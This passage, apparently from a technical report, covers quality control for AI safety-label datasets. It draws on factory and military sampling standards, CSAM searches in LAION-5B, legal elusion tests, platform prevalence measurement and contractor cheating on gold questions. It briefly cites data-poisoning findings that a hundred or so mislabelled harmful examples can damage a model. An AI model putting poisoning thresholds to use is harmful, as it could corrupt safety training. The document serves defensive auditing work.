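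A single error rate does not measure how serious the errors are, as the examples that Zhu and colleagues print show. In BeaverTails, the conversations that the program would move from safe to unsafe include advice on picking a lock, having an affair and fouling the office bathroom to take revenge on colleagues. In an example from Anthropic's data, a user asks for an undetectable poison, but the assistant says only that the poison would act slowly. These labels may well be wrong, but none of the answers would help anyone cause a catastrophe.

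The students relabelled about 194 WildGuardMix prompts from safe to harmful. An expert who spent two minutes on each could grade them all by severity in less than seven hours. If none were dangerous, the upper bound on dangerous mislabels among the difficult prompts would fall from 17 to 0.24 per cent. This assumes that the students had recognised every dangerous prompt as harmful.

Even then, the bound would be 24 times as high as one in 10,000. People checked about 6,300 items across these audits. If all of those items had been drawn at random from one dataset in which one item in 10,000 was dangerously mislabelled, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance that they included no dangerous mislabels.

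If about one text in 10,000 were dangerously mislabelled, only the Protect check covered enough texts in one dataset to expect several such errors. Its 48,218 texts would contain about five. But none of Protect's four categories was designed for weapons, and the paper doesn't report how many harmful texts Gemini misses.

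## Records from firms that screen everything or measure rare harmful items

The audits of public datasets were too small to find errors as rare as one in 10,000. Arms manufacturers and large internet companies, which also deal with rare and serious defects, seldom rely on one small random sample. Some check every item automatically and then test whether that check works. Others label tens of thousands of items a day to measure how often people see harmful content.

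### When it pays to check everything

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control in Japan from 1950, argued that a factory should often inspect either every incoming part or none. The rule comes from his book *Out of the Crisis*, as summarised in SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005). Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item, k₂ the cost of a defect that gets through, and p the share of items that are defective. If inspectors check a fraction f of the items, the average cost per item is

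f × k₁ + (1 − f) × p × k₂ = p × k₂ + f × (k₁ − p × k₂)

The cost changes in a straight line as f goes from 0 to 1, so the cheapest choice is at one end or the other. If p is above k₁/k₂, checking everything is cheapest, and if p is below it, checking nothing is. The factory has to replace a defective item sooner or later, so the replacement's price doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose a check costs $5, which pays for two minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour, and a dangerous mislabel that reaches training costs $50,000. Checking a lot of a million labels then costs $5 million, which breaks even if the lot holds 100 dangerous mislabels, or one in 10,000. Checking everything saves a net $5 million if the lot holds 200 and loses $2.5 million if it holds 50.

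One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit for 30 cents, when fixing a bad one in a finished set cost $30. Testing would break even if 1 per cent of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015 per cent were. The company therefore lost almost 30 cents on each circuit it tested, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so checking them all saved money.

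The assumptions behind the rule suit televisions better than safety labels. The factory buys one kind of part, has spares, and tests the finished product before it leaves. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The defect rate must also be stable, so a factory that has stopped routine inspection still checks the rate occasionally.

AI developers have no final test of this kind, because a damaged model can pass the standard questions. The cost of a missed mislabel therefore includes harm to the public. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, conceded that nobody can calculate the cost of a defective item once it is on the market. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts the logic of the formula but objects to using it for the same reason.

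Mislabels may not all do the same amount of harm. If a model picks up a dangerous habit only after it has seen 100 or 250 examples with the same excuse, the first fifty may do no harm, and damage would jump at a threshold instead of rising in proportion to the number of mislabels, as the formula assumes. If auditors recognise only 60 per cent of dangerous mislabels, each check also prevents only 60 per cent of the expected damage, which raises the break-even point for checking everything to one dangerous mislabel in 6,000.

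A buyer who trusts the cost figures must still find out whether the lot is above or below the break-even rate. The table shows how many labels, drawn at random from a lot of a million, must all pass inspection to show that the lot is below that rate, with a consumer's risk of 5 per cent.

| Cost of one missed error | Break-even rate | Clean checks needed | Cost of those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
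| $5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,990 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,500 | $148,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 950,000 | $4.75 million |

In the first two rows, the audit costs about three times as much as one missed error. The price of each check hardly affects that total, because cheaper checks lower the break-even rate and the audit then needs more of them. In the last row, the audit costs almost as much as checking the whole lot, so a buyer who thinks one missed label could do $5 million of damage might as well check every label.

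Baudin reaches a similar conclusion for a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day from a supplier with three defects in its last million. Without inspection, the next delivery has a 99.6 per cent chance of having no defects. Checking 510 parts raises that to 99.8 per cent, and checking 760 raises it to 99.9 per cent. He instead recommends simple automatic gauges on the production line, which may be less thorough than an inspector but test every part and add no labour.

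### Automatic screens for critical parts

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* (1996) makes this approach a contract requirement. It defines a critical characteristic as one that "must be met to avoid hazardous or unsafe conditions", or that a ship, aircraft or missile needs in order to work. For each critical characteristic, the contractor must either screen every unit automatically or design the manufacturing step so that it cannot produce the defect. The contractor must then sample the output at the strictest of seven levels to verify that the screen works. The standard covers data and records as well as hardware, so a buyer of labels could in principle write it into a contract.

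*A Study on the Attributes Sampling Plans in MIL-STD-1916* (Li, Al-Refaie and Tsao, 2011) reports that the standard's strictest level requires inspecting 3,072 units from any lot of 30,721 or more, and that a single defect fails the lot. A lot of 30,721 with one defective unit still passes 90 per cent of the time. In a lot of a million labels, finding no dangerous mislabels in 3,072 checks supports an upper bound of about 975 in the whole lot, and a lot containing 100 dangerous mislabels passes 74 per cent of the time.

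Such a sample can catch a failed screen only if defects are common before screening. If 1 per cent of incoming units are bad and the screen lets them all through, the sample will contain about 30 of them. If only one in 10,000 is bad, the same failure leaves 100 defects in a million units, and the sample has a 74 per cent chance of missing them all.

Army contractors therefore also test screens with parts they know to be defective. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-0060944B (AR)*, the screen must reject all of these parts, and their number should be at least 0.7 divided by the permitted error rate. For an error rate of one in 1,000, that means 700 parts. This test is lenient, because a screen that misses exactly one defective part in 1,000 passes it about half the time. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take about 3,000 parts.

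The army's overall target is far stricter. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, manufacturing and inspection together should let each critical defect through in no more than one unit in a million. The contractor meets this target by limiting both the production defect rate and the inspection error rate, because multiplying the two gives the share of units that reach the customer with the defect.

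For labels, the same calculation looks attractive. If at most one in 10,000 of the contractor's labels is a dangerous mislabel and the screen misses at most one in 100 of those, a lot of a million labels will retain no more than one dangerous mislabel on average. About 29,500 random checks that find no dangerous mislabels would support the first figure, and a screen that catches all of 299 known mislabels would support the second. Showing the result directly from the finished lot would take 950,000 checks. Each of the two tests has a 5 per cent risk of misleading the buyer, so the combined risk is up to 10 per cent.

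The weakness is again that planted mislabels may be easier to find than real ones. Factories have less of this problem, because an engineer can machine a part slightly too wide and be confident that a gauge will measure it just as it would a real oversized part. The army specification also lets contractors multiply the error rates of two screens in a row. As with two auditors, this is correct only if the screens miss defects independently.

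MIL-STD-1916 requires action beyond the lot in which a critical defect turns up. The contractor must stop defective units from being delivered, tell the government, find and correct the cause, and screen every available unit. A dataset buyer who finds a dangerous recipe marked "safe" could likewise correct that label and search all earlier deliveries for the same excuse.

*Q716 Sampling Procedures* (2020), from General Dynamics' munitions business GD-OTS, normally requires suppliers to inspect every critical characteristic on every unit. For major and minor characteristics, suppliers can use a sampling plan with an acceptable quality level of 0.40 or 0.65 per cent. A labelling contract could make the same distinction by requiring a check of every item for weapons content and allowing sampling for insults.

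### Searching LAION-5B for known images

AI developers have had to search entire training sets for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). LAION-5B is a public list of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images, and developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched it with several automatic methods and found 3,226 suspected items, or about one in 1.8 million.

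At that rate, auditors would have to look at 5.4 million random images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one suspected item. This would take about 7,500 hours at five seconds an image, and they would see only three such items on average. A random audit of ordinary size would almost certainly have found none.

Thiel began with material that was already known. Child protection organisations keep lists of its hashes, which are short codes calculated from image files. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. PhotoDNA calculates a perceptual hash, which depends on what the picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy gets a similar code. The program reports a match if the difference between the two codes is below a chosen threshold.

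Thiel searched for new material with nearest-neighbour search, which compares images by lists of numbers, as Zhu and colleagues did with texts. The program starts from an image already identified as abuse and retrieves the images with the closest lists from among the billions. Thiel also used classifiers, and outside parties then verified new candidates. A search that starts from a confirmed case can find a cluster of similar items that all have the same wrong label, which an audit would miss if it only looked for labels that differ from those of similar items.

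The 3,226 items are only those that these methods found, so the count isn't an upper limit on what was there. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024), outside organisations had validated about a third of the suspected items. LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, later compared its links and images with lists from two child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. The Stanford search had found 1,008 of these, less than half.

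The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on working links to material that LAION's partners knew about. LAION calls it an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The dataset could still contain any number of images missing from the partners' lists.

A buyer of safety labels can use this method by keeping every dangerous mislabel that an audit confirms and searching each new lot for copies and close neighbours. Exact matching will find a recipe that an annotator pasted in twice. A neighbour search may also find a paraphrase, or the same classroom excuse used to ask about a different poison. Neither will reliably find a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised before. Safety datasets also have no equivalent of the shared lists of abuse images. A matching text isn't necessarily mislabelled, since the same recipe may be correctly labelled "unsafe" elsewhere in the lot.

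### A million flags at Amazon

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before it trains its models. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) reported that the scans had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. The company removed them all from its training data and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them. The other 99.60 per cent were false alarms, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

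Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match. The letter doesn't give the number of items scanned, but if it was ten billion, for example, only about one in 9,000 would have been a false alarm.

For filtering the training data, a loose threshold was probably sensible. Removing a million harmless items from a very large collection does little damage, while training on one real abuse image is a serious failure. The harm came from sending the same flags to another organisation, NCMEC. Pfefferkorn writes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon's AI division went from about 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in the first half of 2025. The reports contained neither the image nor its hash, so NCMEC could do little with them. She thinks Amazon probably sent them automatically, without human review.

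The flags also misled the public. Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI", and newspapers and politicians took the 380,000 reports from those six months as evidence of huge numbers of AI-made abuse images. According to Amazon, none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The centre told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false alarms only a week before the press did. A data buyer could mislead people in the same way by publishing the number of flags from a screen as the number of dangerous mislabels.

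Reviewing the flags was still worthwhile by Deming's rule. About one flag in 251 was real, so at $5 a review, each confirmed item would have cost about $1,250 to find, far less than the $50,000 assumed for a missed error. The rule can justify checking one part of a lot but not another. In the earlier example, one in 222 flagged labels was a dangerous mislabel, compared with one in 98,000 of the rest, so a buyer with a break-even rate of one in 10,000 should check all the flagged labels and none of the others.

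That decision depends on knowing the rate among the others. Amazon's letter doesn't estimate how much abuse material its scan missed, and the 4,376 confirmed items aren't enough to work it out. The scan looks only for known images in public web data, so the figures don't cover new images or data from other sources.

### Checking what a screen let through

Lawyers use a standard method called an elusion test to estimate how much a search has missed. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a large collection of emails and files. Software ranks the documents, and lawyers read the ones that look relevant and set the rest aside. To run the test, they read a random sample of the documents they set aside. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that is relevant.

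Suppose the lawyers have found 20,000 relevant documents and set aside 500,000. They read 2,000 of those set aside, chosen at random, and find ten relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5 per cent. At that rate, they estimate that the full 500,000 contain 2,500 missed documents. The search's recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is then 20,000 out of 22,500, or 89 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is probably between 81 and 94 per cent.

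The same test works for a screen of safety labels. Suppose the screen flags 20,000 labels in a lot of a million, and reviewers confirm that 90 of them are dangerous mislabels. Auditors then draw a random sample from the 980,000 labels that passed. If the sample contains no dangerous mislabels, they can calculate an upper bound on the number missed and, from that, the lowest plausible recall.

| Clean checks of passed labels | 95% upper bound on missed mislabels | Lowest plausible recall |
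|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 980 | 8% |
| 28,900 | 100 | 47% |
| 57,000 | 50 | 64% |
| 253,700 | 10 | 90% |

A sample of 3,000 shows almost nothing here, though it would satisfy most lawyers in a case with many relevant documents. The elusion rate alone can also make the screen look better than it is. A rate of 0.01 per cent would mean the screen had missed 98 dangerous mislabels, more than the 90 it caught.

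The screen has hardly reduced the work of proving a limit. For a limit of 100 mislabels, a random audit takes 29,500 checks without the screen, and the elusion test takes 28,900 with it, because the screen removed only 2 per cent of the lot that auditors have to sample. The remaining labels are probably safer, but the auditors can show that only by reading them. Amazon would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it had scanned ten billion items, it would need about 6.8 million clean checks to show that the scan caught at least half of the abuse images. That is six times the number of flags it had to review.

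Testing the screen with planted mislabels takes far fewer checks. Catching 59 out of 59 would support a sensitivity of at least 95 per cent, which, with 90 confirmed mislabels, would suggest that the screen missed about five at most. The elusion test needs 253,700 checks for a weaker result, but it doesn't assume that unknown mislabels resemble planted ones.

A few precautions make an elusion test more trustworthy. The buyer should fix the screen's threshold before drawing the sample. The auditors shouldn't see the screen's scores, and planted items can help keep them alert. Most importantly, an excuse that gets a harmful item past the screen must not also get it past the auditors.

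If the auditors find one dangerous mislabel in a sample of 3,000, the best estimate is that the screen missed about 330 in the whole pile, with an upper bound of about 1,550. The buyer can then improve the screen and run it again. The next elusion test needs a new random sample, because the improved screen will do well on the error that prompted the change.

### How platforms measure rare violations

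Social media companies have measured rare harmful content for years, usually to find out how much of it people see. In 2019, Facebook explained a measure it calls prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts that break its rules. Its staff label a sample of the content people saw. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. Prevalence includes posts that nobody reported or detected, which a count of removed posts leaves out.

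Uniform sampling works poorly when violations are rare, as YouTube found when estimating the share of videos that broke its rules. In a post quoted in Curated SQL's *Sampling and Estimating Rare Events*, Yi Liu explains that estimating this share to within 20 per cent requires about 100 violating videos in the sample. For the rarer kinds of violation, a uniform sample often contained none. If one video in 10,000 broke a rule, reviewers would have to watch about a million videos to find 100 violations.

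Pinterest, a site where users share and collect images, now combines risk-weighted sampling with labelling by AI models. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run daily for more than a year. Each post gets a sampling weight of

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ determine how strongly the sample favours popular and suspicious posts, and the small constant ε ensures that posts with very low scores can still be drawn. A post too new to have a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. With both exponents at 1, a post with 10,000 views and a score of 0.9 is 900 times as likely to be drawn as one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.01.

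Pinterest has tens of millions of posts to choose from each day, so the program draws the sample in a single pass. For each post, it picks a random number between 0 and 1, takes its negative logarithm and divides the result by the post's weight. It keeps the posts with the smallest values. An AI model then reads each sampled post's text and images along with the written policy, and returns a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence. The final estimate uses inverse-probability weighting to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

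Before Pinterest measures a new policy, the AI labeller has to reach a minimum standard on a gold set, which is a set of examples labelled by policy experts. After that, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team repeats the test on fresh gold sets in case the model, the policy or the content has changed. The labeller's accuracy was within about 3.2 per cent of that of human reviewers. AI labelling cost about 95 per cent less than human labelling and took less than a day instead of days or weeks.

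The table gives the reported results for three policy areas that the company doesn't name. The third column compares the share of violations in the risk-weighted sample with the share in a sample weighted only by views. The last column gives the smallest week-to-week change that the system would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Policy area | Labels a day | Increase in violations found per label | Detectable weekly change |
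|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times | 5.0% |

These changes are relative, so a 5 per cent rise could be from 1.00 to 1.05 per cent of views. Dobi and colleagues keep the rates confidential, but the published figures imply a minimum rate. By their formula, detecting a weekly change of 6.5 per cent requires a daily margin of error of about 8.6 per cent, which takes at least 525 violations in each day's sample. Area B's 100,000 labels would contain that many only if at least about one view in 2,200 went to a violating post. At one in 10,000, the same precision would require about 460,000 labels a day.

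The AI labeller's mistakes also limit the system. If one view in 2,200 is a violation and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, the measured prevalence is about three times the true one. Dobi and colleagues give a formula to correct for such errors, but in daily use they prefer to monitor the error rates and leave the main figure uncorrected. A constant false-alarm rate distorts week-by-week comparisons, which are the system's main purpose, less than it distorts the prevalence figure itself. They also report that in many policy areas, daily changes came more from doubtful verdicts and shifts in topic than from sample size, so more labels alone wouldn't have helped.

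Prevalence is also the wrong quantity for bounding catastrophic mislabels, because it depends on views. A post with three viewers that explains how to make a nerve agent barely affects Pinterest's figure. But a text's popularity on the web doesn't determine how often a model trains on it, so an obscure recipe can count as much as a famous one. A buyer who adopts the method should weight the sample by risk or potential harm, not by views.

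Pinterest found that, across its policies, prevalence was only weakly related to the number of confirmed user reports, which supports measuring prevalence instead of waiting for complaints. The company's costs also change the result of Deming's rule. If an AI model checks labels for 25 cents each instead of an expert's $5, screening a million costs $250,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, experts review about 10,000 flags, which adds $50,000. If the screen catches 90 per cent of dangerous mislabels and each would have cost $50,000, it pays for itself when the lot contains seven or more. An elusion test to show that the screen missed no more than about ten would still take more than 250,000 expert checks and cost around $1.3 million.

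## Contractor failures, clustered errors and labellers who know the checks

People who label data, unlike machines that make shell casings, can change their work to suit the inspector, and many are paid by the task. Their errors may also come in clusters, because one careless person can label hundreds of examples. Clustering doesn't weaken an audit that samples individual labels at random, but it can make an audit of whole batches almost useless. If labellers know which items the buyer will check, neither kind of audit is much help.

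### Reports from Scale AI and other suppliers

Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, hires independent contractors through platforms such as Remotasks and Outlier. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to provide Google with training data from qualified people. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that contributors submitted large amounts of spam to the programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents define spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

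Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught by Scale returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and that Scale once put 800 spammers into the manager's team, where they spammed every task. HackerNoon's *Meta’s $14B Bet on Scale AI Backfires, Triggers AI Trust Crisis* quotes the phrase "transparently shoddy work that managed to evade detection" from project logs.

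Scale's spokesperson Joe Osborne, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards that removed spam "before anything goes to customers". The reports don't establish how much bad work reached Google, and it may not have included any safety labels. OpenAI decided to phase out its work with Scale in June 2025, but that doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI told Fortune, for *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025), that it had been looking for more specialised data.

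A year later, similar problems turned up among contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026) spoke to three of them for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which employed two of the three, replied that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

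A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Someone who chooses at random in 200 preference pairs, each with a dangerous answer and a refusal, will mark about 100 dangerous answers as preferred, which is the lower end of the range that did damage in the poisoning experiments.

These anecdotes don't give an error rate for the industry, but they are good evidence that errors don't always scatter evenly across a lot. Errors can cluster by tool as well as by person. If fifty annotators paste their tasks into the same chatbot, an excuse that causes the chatbot to mislabel an item will produce the same mislabel in the work of all fifty.

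### One careless annotator among 200

Suppose 200 annotators label 500 examples each, and one of them makes 100 dangerous mislabels while the others make none. The buyer can afford to check 3,000 examples, or 3 per cent of the lot. The table compares three ways of choosing those examples, again assuming that auditors recognise every dangerous mislabel they read.

| Labels checked | Chance of finding a mislabel if one annotator made all 100 | Chance if the 100 are scattered at random |
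|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random from the lot | 95% | 95% |
| 15 at random from each annotator | 97% | 95% |
| All the work of six random annotators | 3% | 95% |

Checking all the work of six annotators is inadequate because it finds the mislabels only if one of those six made them. To have a 95 per cent chance of including the annotator responsible, the buyer would have to check the work of 190 of the 200 annotators, or 95,000 labels.

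The random sample works equally well in both columns, so the buyer doesn't have to correct the earlier formulas for clustering.

Taking 15 labels from each annotator works slightly better than a simple random sample, which may by chance include only a few of the careless annotator's labels. But 15 checks are a weak test of any one person. If an annotator makes ten dangerous mislabels instead of 100, the checks will find at least one only about 26 per cent of the time.

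Clustering helps once the auditors have found a mislabel, because they can then read the rest of that annotator's work in about 16 hours and correct all 100 mislabels. If the mislabels were scattered among 100 annotators, the same audit would find about three of them and give little indication of where the other 97 were.

For this to work, each label has to carry a code that identifies the person who made it. A contract can require that, but an account doesn't always correspond to one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier. If a careless annotator works through four accounts, an auditor who reads everything from one of them will find only some of the mislabels. This doesn't change the random sample's 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

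### How plant inspectors deal with clustered pests

Border inspectors who check imported fruit and flowers have the same problem, since pests often infest some boxes and not others. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), known as ISPM 31, includes a formula for this in an appendix. Suppose inspectors open m boxes of n units each and examine every unit. If a share f of all units is infested, the chance that they find nothing is approximately

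(1 + nθ)^(−mf/θ)

Here θ measures how strongly the infested units cluster, from nearly 0 for no clustering up to 1. Setting the expression equal to the consumer's risk, β, gives the number of boxes to open:

m = θ × ln(1/β) / (f × ln(1 + nθ))

An annotator's complete work corresponds to a box of 500 units. If 100 in 100,000 are mislabels, f is 0.1 per cent. When β is 5 per cent, the formula gives these numbers.

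| Clustering, θ | Annotators to check in full | Labels to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | 6 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 17 | 8,500 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 38,500 |
| 0.25 | 155 | 77,500 |

The example with one careless annotator has a θ of about 0.25. The formula gives 155 annotators instead of the exact 190 because it assumes a very large number of annotators whose error rates vary smoothly.

Inspectors who take one unit from each randomly chosen box are as likely to find an infestation with clustering as without it, because θ disappears from the standard's exact formula when n is 1. The standard's statement that clustering "will always lower the likelihood of finding an infestation" is therefore too broad, although it is true of the last row of the earlier table. Inspectors open whole boxes because that is easier in a warehouse. A buyer of labels has no such reason to sample in groups, since a computer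 can draw any single label from the lot as easily as any other.

The International Plant Protection Convention also concedes that inspectors usually can't use the formula because they don't know the degree of clustering. It recommends stratified sampling when clustering is likely. For labels, that means sampling from every annotator and every delivery.

### Test questions that labellers can recognise

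Many labelling platforms test annotators with questions whose answers the buyer already knows, often called gold questions. Annotators who get too many wrong lose the job. These questions check annotators while they work, whereas the planted errors described earlier measure how well auditors find mistakes afterwards.

An expert has to answer each test question first, so a buyer usually has few of them and shows the same ones to many workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed how workers could exploit this reuse. In their example, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions, each answered by three workers, and 100 test questions. Each worker starts with ten test questions, then gets pages of ten questions that each include one test question. If every worker completes the maximum of nine such pages, each test question appears about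 14 times and each ordinary question three times.

Workers could therefore identify the test questions by counting how often each question appeared. Checco and colleagues designed a scheme in which a browser plug-in turns each question into a short code and sends it to a shared server. Similar questions get similar codes, so small changes in wording don't hide a repeated question. The server counts how often each code has appeared and warns workers about questions that are probably tests.

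They simulated the scheme with the records of two real jobs in which people had classified political sentences. When all the simulated workers used the plug-in and answered only the questions it flagged, they finished some versions of the first job in a fifth of the usual time, and their accuracy on the test questions stayed above the 70 per cent pass mark. In the second job, which had 76,183 answers, they saved about half the time. When only a tenth of the workers took part, they saved almost nothing.

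Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. When Checco and colleagues gave them the warnings, they spent more time on the flagged questions without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. The experiments therefore show that workers can cheat in this way, but not that they usually do.

Buyers can make test questions harder to recognise by using more of them. In the paper's model, with a quarter of the work done and an average of 30 questions answered per worker, the chance of recognising a test question fell below 20 per cent when test questions made up more than 16 per cent of the job. At that share, a lot of a million labels would need about 160,000 test questions, which would take an expert more than 5,000 hours to answer. By comparison, the random audit for a tolerance count of 100 takes 29,500 checks.

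Workers can also recognise a test question by its content. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of test with 90 annotators judging preference pairs. One kind contained an obvious instruction, such as "select the first option". The other looked like an ordinary pair, but was one where an AI model predicted with high confidence which answer people would prefer. Annotators who passed all their tests labelled the remaining pairs more accurately than those who failed any, and this difference was larger for the disguised tests.

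But choosing pairs with a very certain answer makes the tests easy. The tests are unlikely to include a poison recipe with a classroom excuse, because the excuse makes the right answer less obvious. An annotator may pass every test by paying attention and still mislabel every such recipe.

Liu and colleagues also analysed annotators who choose how hard to work for a bonus. If effort were fixed, adding test questions would very quickly remove luck from who passes. But as the test becomes more precise, a calculating annotator can aim only slightly above the pass mark, so luck still affects the outcome. The variance of the result therefore falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. By this rule, going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the variance about fourteenfold.

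Some tests work better when people know about them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* tested visible gold, which is test questions that workers can recognise as tests, on tasks such as marking objects in pictures. Quality held up best when workers were tested at the start and regularly afterwards, with warnings and bonuses based on their results. Visible gold is therefore a good way to improve work, but a worker's score on it is a poor estimate of their error rate on other items.

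### Choosing the sample after delivery

The simplest defence is to choose the sample only after the contractor has delivered the complete lot. The buyer stores an unchangeable copy of the lot, then draws the sample with new random numbers. Nobody can take special care over the sampled labels without knowing in advance which they will be. The contract can openly state the sample size and acceptance number, since a contractor who knows only these has to get the whole lot right.

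Checking every hundredth label is much less secure. The International Plant Protection Convention warns that sampling at fixed intervals gives biased results if pests occur at similar intervals. A labeller who worked out the interval could produce that pattern on purpose.

Even partial knowledge of which labels will be checked weakens an audit. Suppose the buyer plans 29,500 checks on a million-label lot, but the contractor can predict 40 per cent of the sample and corrects those labels. If 100 dangerous mislabels remain among the other labels, the chance that the audit misses them all rises from 5 to about 16 per cent.

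The buyer therefore has to keep the audit list secret until the lot is final. At least one supplier has left similar records exposed. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale kept spreadsheets that rated contractors as "low quality" or "cheating" in public Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit.

Secrecy about methods is harder to judge. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid reviewers from telling annotators why they suspect AI use, because that would make AI use easier to hide. This makes sense for catching cheats, but honest annotators need to know which excuses fooled them. A buyer can explain the errors found in the last lot without revealing anything about the next lot's sample.

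Auditors also have to choose some items at random from every stratum, however safe it seems. If annotators learn that auditors read only weapons questions, they can put less effort into everything else. The worst-case calculation for stratified sampling also requires a minimum random sample from each stratum.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) describes a way for a buyer to pick out the best work after delivery, even when most workers may be unreliable and the unreliable ones collude. The method needs no test questions, only a small number of the buyer's own judgements. However, its guarantee concerns average quality, and the number of judgements required grows with the square of the precision. A guarantee ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many judgements, so the method is poorly suited to errors as rare as one in 10,000.

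### When a lot fails

A failed lot shouldn't be audited again unless it has been changed. The International Plant Protection Convention calls it unacceptable to repeat a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. A lot at the tolerance limit passes a single audit 5 per cent of the time. If the contractor could demand a new sample after each failure, the lot would pass within two attempts nearly 10 per cent of the time and within three about 14 per cent.

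Someone has to recheck the whole lot, as in Dodge and Romig's procedure, and the buyer then has to audit the corrected version. Rechecking alone isn't enough, because if the contractor's reviewers recognise 60 per cent of dangerous mislabels, a lot that contained 200 will still contain about 80. The new audit needs a new random sample, as an elusion test does.

When all the errors found come from one annotator, the first sample doesn't fully support removing that person's work and accepting the rest. Suppose two of the 200 annotators had each made 100 dangerous mislabels. The audit of 3,000 random labels would find errors by only one of them about 9 per cent of the time, and the buyer would then accept the other's work. Auditing a new sample of about 3,000 from the remaining labels brings the risk back to 5 per cent or less, and is far less work than rechecking 100,000.

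Inspection should also become stricter after lots fail. Under Military Standard 105E, the factory standard, inspectors switch to a tighter plan when two out of five consecutive lots fail. They return to the normal plan after five consecutive lots pass.

Whether such a rule is useful for dangerous mislabels depends on the acceptance number. In the earlier example, the tolerance rate was 0.1 per cent and a good contractor delivered 0.01 per cent. A zero-defect plan failed 26 per cent of that contractor's lots, so at least two lots in a group of five would fail, triggering the rule, about 39 per cent of the time. The plan that allows two dangerous mislabels failed only 2.6 per cent of lots, so fewer than one in 100 groups of five would trigger the rule. A buyer who wants a switching rule should therefore allow a few errors in the sample, so that good contractors rarely trigger it by chance.

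The tighter plan could halve the tolerance rate, which would double the sample from 6,290 to about 12,600 checks. But the buyer should follow up on every confirmed dangerous mislabel, even if the lot passes.

### What a clean record justifies

The same military standard lets inspectors check less after a run of good lots. This is risky for safety labels because a new annotator may have joined since the last audit.

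Suppose a buyer normally checks 3,000 random labels in each lot of 100,000. Reducing the audit to 1,000 checks a lot lowers the chance of catching a new annotator who makes 100 dangerous mislabels from 95 to 63 per cent. Checking 3,000 labels in every third lot takes the same work, but catches an annotator who appears in only one lot about 32 per cent of the time, because the buyer usually doesn't check that lot. Checking the complete work of a few annotators has the same weakness. If the annotator made 100 mislabels in each of three consecutive lots, both 1,000 checks a lot and 3,000 checks every third lot would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

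A rule that rewards a good record can affect that record, because a contractor who knows that ten clean lots lead to lighter checks has a reason to put its best annotators on the first ten. If an account is sold, its history is no evidence about the new owner.

A clean record still helps in choosing the acceptance number, as in Dodge and Romig's method. It may also justify fewer checks for ordinary errors, which show up quickly in any sample, but it doesn't justify dropping the random minimum for dangerous errors.

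### Quality control for a 2026 guard-model dataset

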